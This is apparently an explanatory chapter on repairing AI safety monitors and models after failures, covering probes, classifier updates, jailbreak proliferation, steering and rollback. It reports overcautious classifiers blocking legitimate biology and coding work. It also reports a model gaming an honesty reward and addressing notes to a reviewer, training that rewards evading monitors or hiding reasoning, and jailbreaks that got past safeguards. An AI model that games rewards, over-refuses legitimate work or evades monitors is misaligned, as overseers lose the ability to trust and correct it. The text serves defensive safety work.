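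Some repairs change only the prompt. After the incidents in its hacking tests, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if a configuration mistake leaves the connection open and makes the claim false.

### Three ways to change a monitor

Moving a threshold is the quickest change because it requires no training. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, lowering the probe's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more attacks and raises false alarms from 20 to 100. But if a new jailbreak scores only 0.1, a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag at least 900 harmless prompts.

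In a cascade, the operator can lower the threshold for escalation without directly refusing anyone. But an attack that the probe misses may still get through after escalation in a system like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the probe's logit carries 55% of the weight in the final decision. Suppose the probe gives an attack a logit of −3 and the final threshold is 0. To block the attack, the second-stage text classifier must then give a logit above 3.67, which corresponds to a probability of about 97.5% that the exchange is harmful.

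Retraining the probe can fix the blind spot itself. The developer needs examples of the failure and harmless examples that resemble it, along with the old training data so that the probe doesn't get worse at detecting older attacks. The developer has to run the new examples through the main model to get their activations. After retraining, the developer also has to choose a new threshold, because a score of 0.8 from the new probe may not mean the same thing as 0.8 from the old one.

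Adding training data doesn't always improve a probe. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more didn't help. New examples are probably most useful when they show a kind of attack missing from the old ones.

The developer can also add a second probe for the new failure and leave the first one unchanged. This is easy to undo and can't make the first probe less accurate, but the false alarms add up. If each probe flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and no two flag the same ones, twenty probes together flag 2%. A team that adds a probe after every incident will eventually have to merge some of them.

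| Change | Data needed | Time | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Scores for known attacks and for thousands of harmless cases | Minutes, if the scores already exist | False alarms at the new threshold |
| Retrain the probe | New attacks, harmless lookalikes and the old training data | Mostly the time to collect and label examples | Old attacks as well as new ones |
| Add a probe | New attacks and harmless lookalikes | Similar to retraining | False alarms from all the probes together |

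### Learning from a few examples

Responders may have only one example of a new attack, which is too little to train on directly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a defence can work when it starts from so few examples. In a step they called proliferation, they had a language model summarise the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and then write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, aiming for 1,000 per strategy.

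The team attacked three language models with six strategies. They tested each defence on more attacks of the kind used to build it, and on variants that weren't. For example, a defence built using requests written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, might be tested on requests in Morse code.

The best defence was a text classifier fine-tuned on the generated jailbreaks. With one observed example per strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on familiar attacks and 93.6% on the variants. Most of this reduction depended on proliferation. About 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded when the researchers only repeated the observed example, compared with about 1.3% when they generated the full set of jailbreaks.

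None of the defences read the guarded model's activations. The closest was a logistic regression on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to summarise each prompt. Its performance dropped more on unseen variants than the fine-tuned classifier's did. A probe retrained on a handful of attacks might also generalise less well, but this is only weak evidence for that, because an embedding holds much less information than a large model's activations.

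The fine-tuned classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. But Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, the same collection that supplied the harmless training prompts, which they acknowledge probably helped keep refusals low. They also chose their attack variants in advance, whereas a real attacker can study the updated defence and design a new attack. The approach works only if someone discovers the successful jailbreak afterwards, so it is better suited to harms that take many exchanges to carry out than to those where a single answer is enough.

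Anthropic has since used a related method before launch, to train the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5. It started with a set of harmful exchanges, altered them to imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most, and repeatedly added attacks written by automated red-teamers. Generating attacks in advance leaves responders with fewer new ones to learn from later, but it doesn't remove the need to respond.

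### The redeployment of Fable 5

The most prominent public repair of a monitor came after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which Anthropic said had already been red-teamed for thousands of hours. In response, the US government imposed export controls that barred only foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

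Anthropic then worked with the government to train an improved classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but the announcement doesn't quantify the increase. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong.

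The 99% figure is good evidence that the repair works against the technique Amazon reported, but much weaker evidence that it works against variations, which were the harder test in *Rapid Response*. CAISI's verdict doesn't show whether the repair works against variations either, because it applied equally to the safeguards that Amazon had got past.

Fable 5's cyber safeguard combines an activation probe with a text classifier. Anthropic hasn't made public whether it changed the probe, the classifier or both. The case therefore shows only that a developer can update a system containing a probe within weeks.

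Two months later, Anthropic relaxed the policy behind the repair. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced on 1 September that the new model could be used to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. From the start, Anthropic had described the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work, so the June repair may have done more to get the model back online than to reduce danger.

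According to the same announcement, there would be around 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session, partly because of the change in policy. If 40 of every 100 earlier interventions had been for vulnerability finding, allowing it would account for two-thirds of the reduction without making the classifier any more accurate. The reduction still matters commercially. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes a company founder whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

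### The August biology update

Fable 5's biology safeguard had the opposite problem of blocking almost everything. Raising the threshold would have let more requests through, but not necessarily the legitimate ones. A scientist making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a legitimate request can look more dangerous than a carefully disguised harmful one.

Anthropic instead changed what the classifier was trained to block. Over several weeks, Anthropic took these steps:

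1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to block, describing the harmless uses in detail.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback.
3. It produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research that could serve harmful ends.

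In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Most questions about symptoms and lab results no longer fall back to a weaker model, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August post applies it to all biology-related fallbacks, while the September announcement applies it to those triggered by harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 fallbacks were correct and the new classifier still catches all of them. An 85% cut in all fallbacks leaves 150, so false alarms drop from 900 to 50, or by 94%. Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses, which a responder would also want to know.

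Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether this classifier reads activations or text. It calls its biology classifiers "smaller, automated AI systems", which sounds like text classifiers but could also include a probe, which reads activations. Anthropic describes its cyber classifiers in nearly the same words, and those do include a probe.

### Steering as a repair

Activations can play a more direct part in repairing the model itself, through steering. For an activation h and a direction v:

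h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α pushes the model away from whatever v represents. Steering doesn't change the weights, so an operator can start or stop it without retraining.

One way to find v is to build a persona vector, a direction that corresponds to a character trait such as flattery. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the procedure can start from nothing more than a written description of the trait. It collects activations from one group of replies that show the trait and another group that don't, then subtracts the averages:

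v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for the others. The persona vector is their difference, (2, 0). A new reply with an activation of (2.6, 0.8) lies closer to the flattering average along that direction, so the vector can serve as a monitor. Steering with α = −0.5 moves the activation to (1.6, 0.8).

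A developer can also use the vector to screen training data by running the model on each proposed example and setting aside those whose activations lie unusually far along v. This could catch a dataset that would make the model more flattering even if no single example looks bad to a reader. It would also flag examples that merely discuss flattery, so someone has to read the flagged examples.

Another option is to add the trait's direction to the model's activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. If the steering already makes the model flattering, training on flattering examples should change the weights less in that direction. In principle, the finished model then has less of the trait and needs no steering when users talk to it.

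Steering may affect more than the trait. The two groups of replies could differ in length or tone as well as flattery, and v would include those differences. OpenAI required 90% coherence in its search for persona features, which is a sensible standard for an experiment, but a product that garbled one answer in ten would be unusable. A developer would have to test the steered model's general abilities at several steering strengths and choose one that suppresses the trait without doing much other damage.

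Steering can also disrupt the monitor. If a probe with weights w reads the steered activation, its logit changes by:

change in logit = α(w·v)

With α = −0.5, v = (2, 0) and w = (1.5, −1), the change is −1.5. A token that scored 0.73 now scores 0.38, whether or not the model's behaviour has improved. A developer who sees fewer alarms after switching on steering could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the fix worked.

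The closest thing to a published case of steering in a live product is Fable 5's short-lived hidden safeguard. The system card passage that Willison quotes lists steering as one possible method but doesn't establish whether it was used. The safeguard was meant to make the model less useful to certain people, not to repair a fault. The case shows that a developer considered steering practical enough for a public model, but it provides no evidence of how well steering repairs faults.

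### Rolling back and retraining

Further training changes the model's weights, so the repair doesn't depend on extra software running beside the model. The developer collects examples of the right behaviour in situations like the one that went wrong, or builds practice tasks that reward that behaviour, as Anthropic did with its alignment environments. The new training may weaken unrelated abilities, so the developer needs to repeat the tests the model passed before.

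If the fault came from recent training, rolling back to an earlier checkpoint may be cleaner. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks before resuming. With the original tasks, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

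The signs in this case were visible in the model's text, and Anthropic caught them early enough that going back meant losing only three days. Faults in training tasks can be much more widespread. In April, the company froze its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could exploit. It reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so better detection alone wouldn't have kept every flawed task out.

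### Keeping a probe working after an update

Retraining the main model can break its probe, even if the update is unrelated to what the probe detects. Suppose harmless requests have an activation of (0, 0) in the old model and harmful ones have (2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) and a constant of −1 gives them logits of −1 and +1, so it separates them correctly.

After an update, harmful requests have an activation of (0.8, 1.8). The activations still separate them from harmless requests about as clearly as before, but along a different direction, so the old probe gives them a logit of −0.2 and misses them. Changing the probe's weights to (0.4, 0.9) would raise the logit to 0.94.

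For the public red-teaming contest on Opus 4.8, Anthropic could reuse Fable 5's text classifier and had to retrain only the probe, using the same training data. This suggests that a probe's labelled examples, which take the most work to produce, can be reused for a new model. The developer still has to recompute the activations, fit new weights, choose a new threshold and repeat the tests.

Small updates may not need all of this. A team can keep a fixed set of labelled conversations, run them through each new version of the model and compare the probe's scores with its earlier scores. Live flag rates are less reliable, since they also change when users start asking about different things.

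Training a model against its monitor can cause the same kind of failure, since moving the activation from (2, 0) to (0.8, 1.8) lowers the probe's score without changing the behaviour. A real activation has thousands of dimensions and a linear probe measures only one direction, so there are many ways to lower the score while the behaviour stays the same.

Training can reward a model for evading a monitor even if nobody adds the monitor's score to the reward. If the monitor ends a training task whenever it detects an escape attempt, a model that escapes undetected can still finish the task and earn the reward. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier it uses during reinforcement learning to avoid rewarding evasion. Leaving flagged attempts out of the training data removes the penalty for getting caught, but undetected attempts that succeed still earn a reward. Developers also worry that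 training on a model's chain of thought could teach it to hide its reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid such training, but found that a fraction of its runs had included it by accident.

A monitor that the developer keeps out of training gives limited protection if it reads nearly the same signal as one used in training. A change that hides the behaviour from one may also hide it from the other.

### Checking a fix before release

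A release check can begin by replaying the incident. Scoring the saved transcript once shows whether a new monitor catches that particular attack. If the developer changed the model instead, they have to generate hundreds or thousands of new replies, depending on how rare the failure was.

The next step is to test variants of the original failure, ideally written by people or models that had no part in the repair. Some attacks need only a little work to get past an update. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards, had found a jailbreak for an earlier version that let a protected Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in Firefox. The group took five days to adapt the jailbreak to the version that launched, so the update had made the attack harder but hadn't stopped it.

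Automated attackers can repeat such tests after every change. Anthropic built one from a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse. It has up to 400 turns to get a protected model to complete a short hacking task, and it can go back and try again after a block. It succeeded on 57% of tasks against Opus 4.8's default safeguards and 5% against Fable 5's. Anthropic chose tasks that weaker Claude models could usually complete without interference, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Otherwise, a developer might credit a fix for stopping something the model couldn't do anyway.

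The developer then measures false alarms on ordinary traffic not used in training, with separate test sets for legitimate work that resembles an attack. For hacking, a good starting point is the list of uses that Anthropic wants its cyber classifiers to allow. The list includes debugging, log analysis, malware reverse engineering and incident response, the work that commercial safeguards blocked at Hugging Face in July.

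Running the new monitor in shadow alongside the old one shows how it behaves on current traffic. Reviewers can concentrate on the exchanges where the two disagree. Suppose that out of a million exchanges, the old monitor flags 500, the new one flags 700, and 450 are flagged by both. The reviewers need to read only 300 exchanges: 50 that only the old monitor flags and 250 that only the new one flags. They can then judge whether the extra flags are mostly attacks or mostly harmless requests, such as chemistry homework.

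During a serious incident, the attack continues while the team waits for a shadow run to finish. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms how severe the jailbreak is. A narrow block on the known attack, or a temporary fallback to a weaker model, can give the team time to test a more lasting fix.

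The operator also needs a way to undo the fix if it causes problems. Steering is the easiest fix to undo, since setting α to zero restores the original activations. For other fixes, the operator should save the old model, its probe and its thresholds together. If the operator restored the old model but kept the new probe, the probe would be reading activations from a different model than the one it was trained on.
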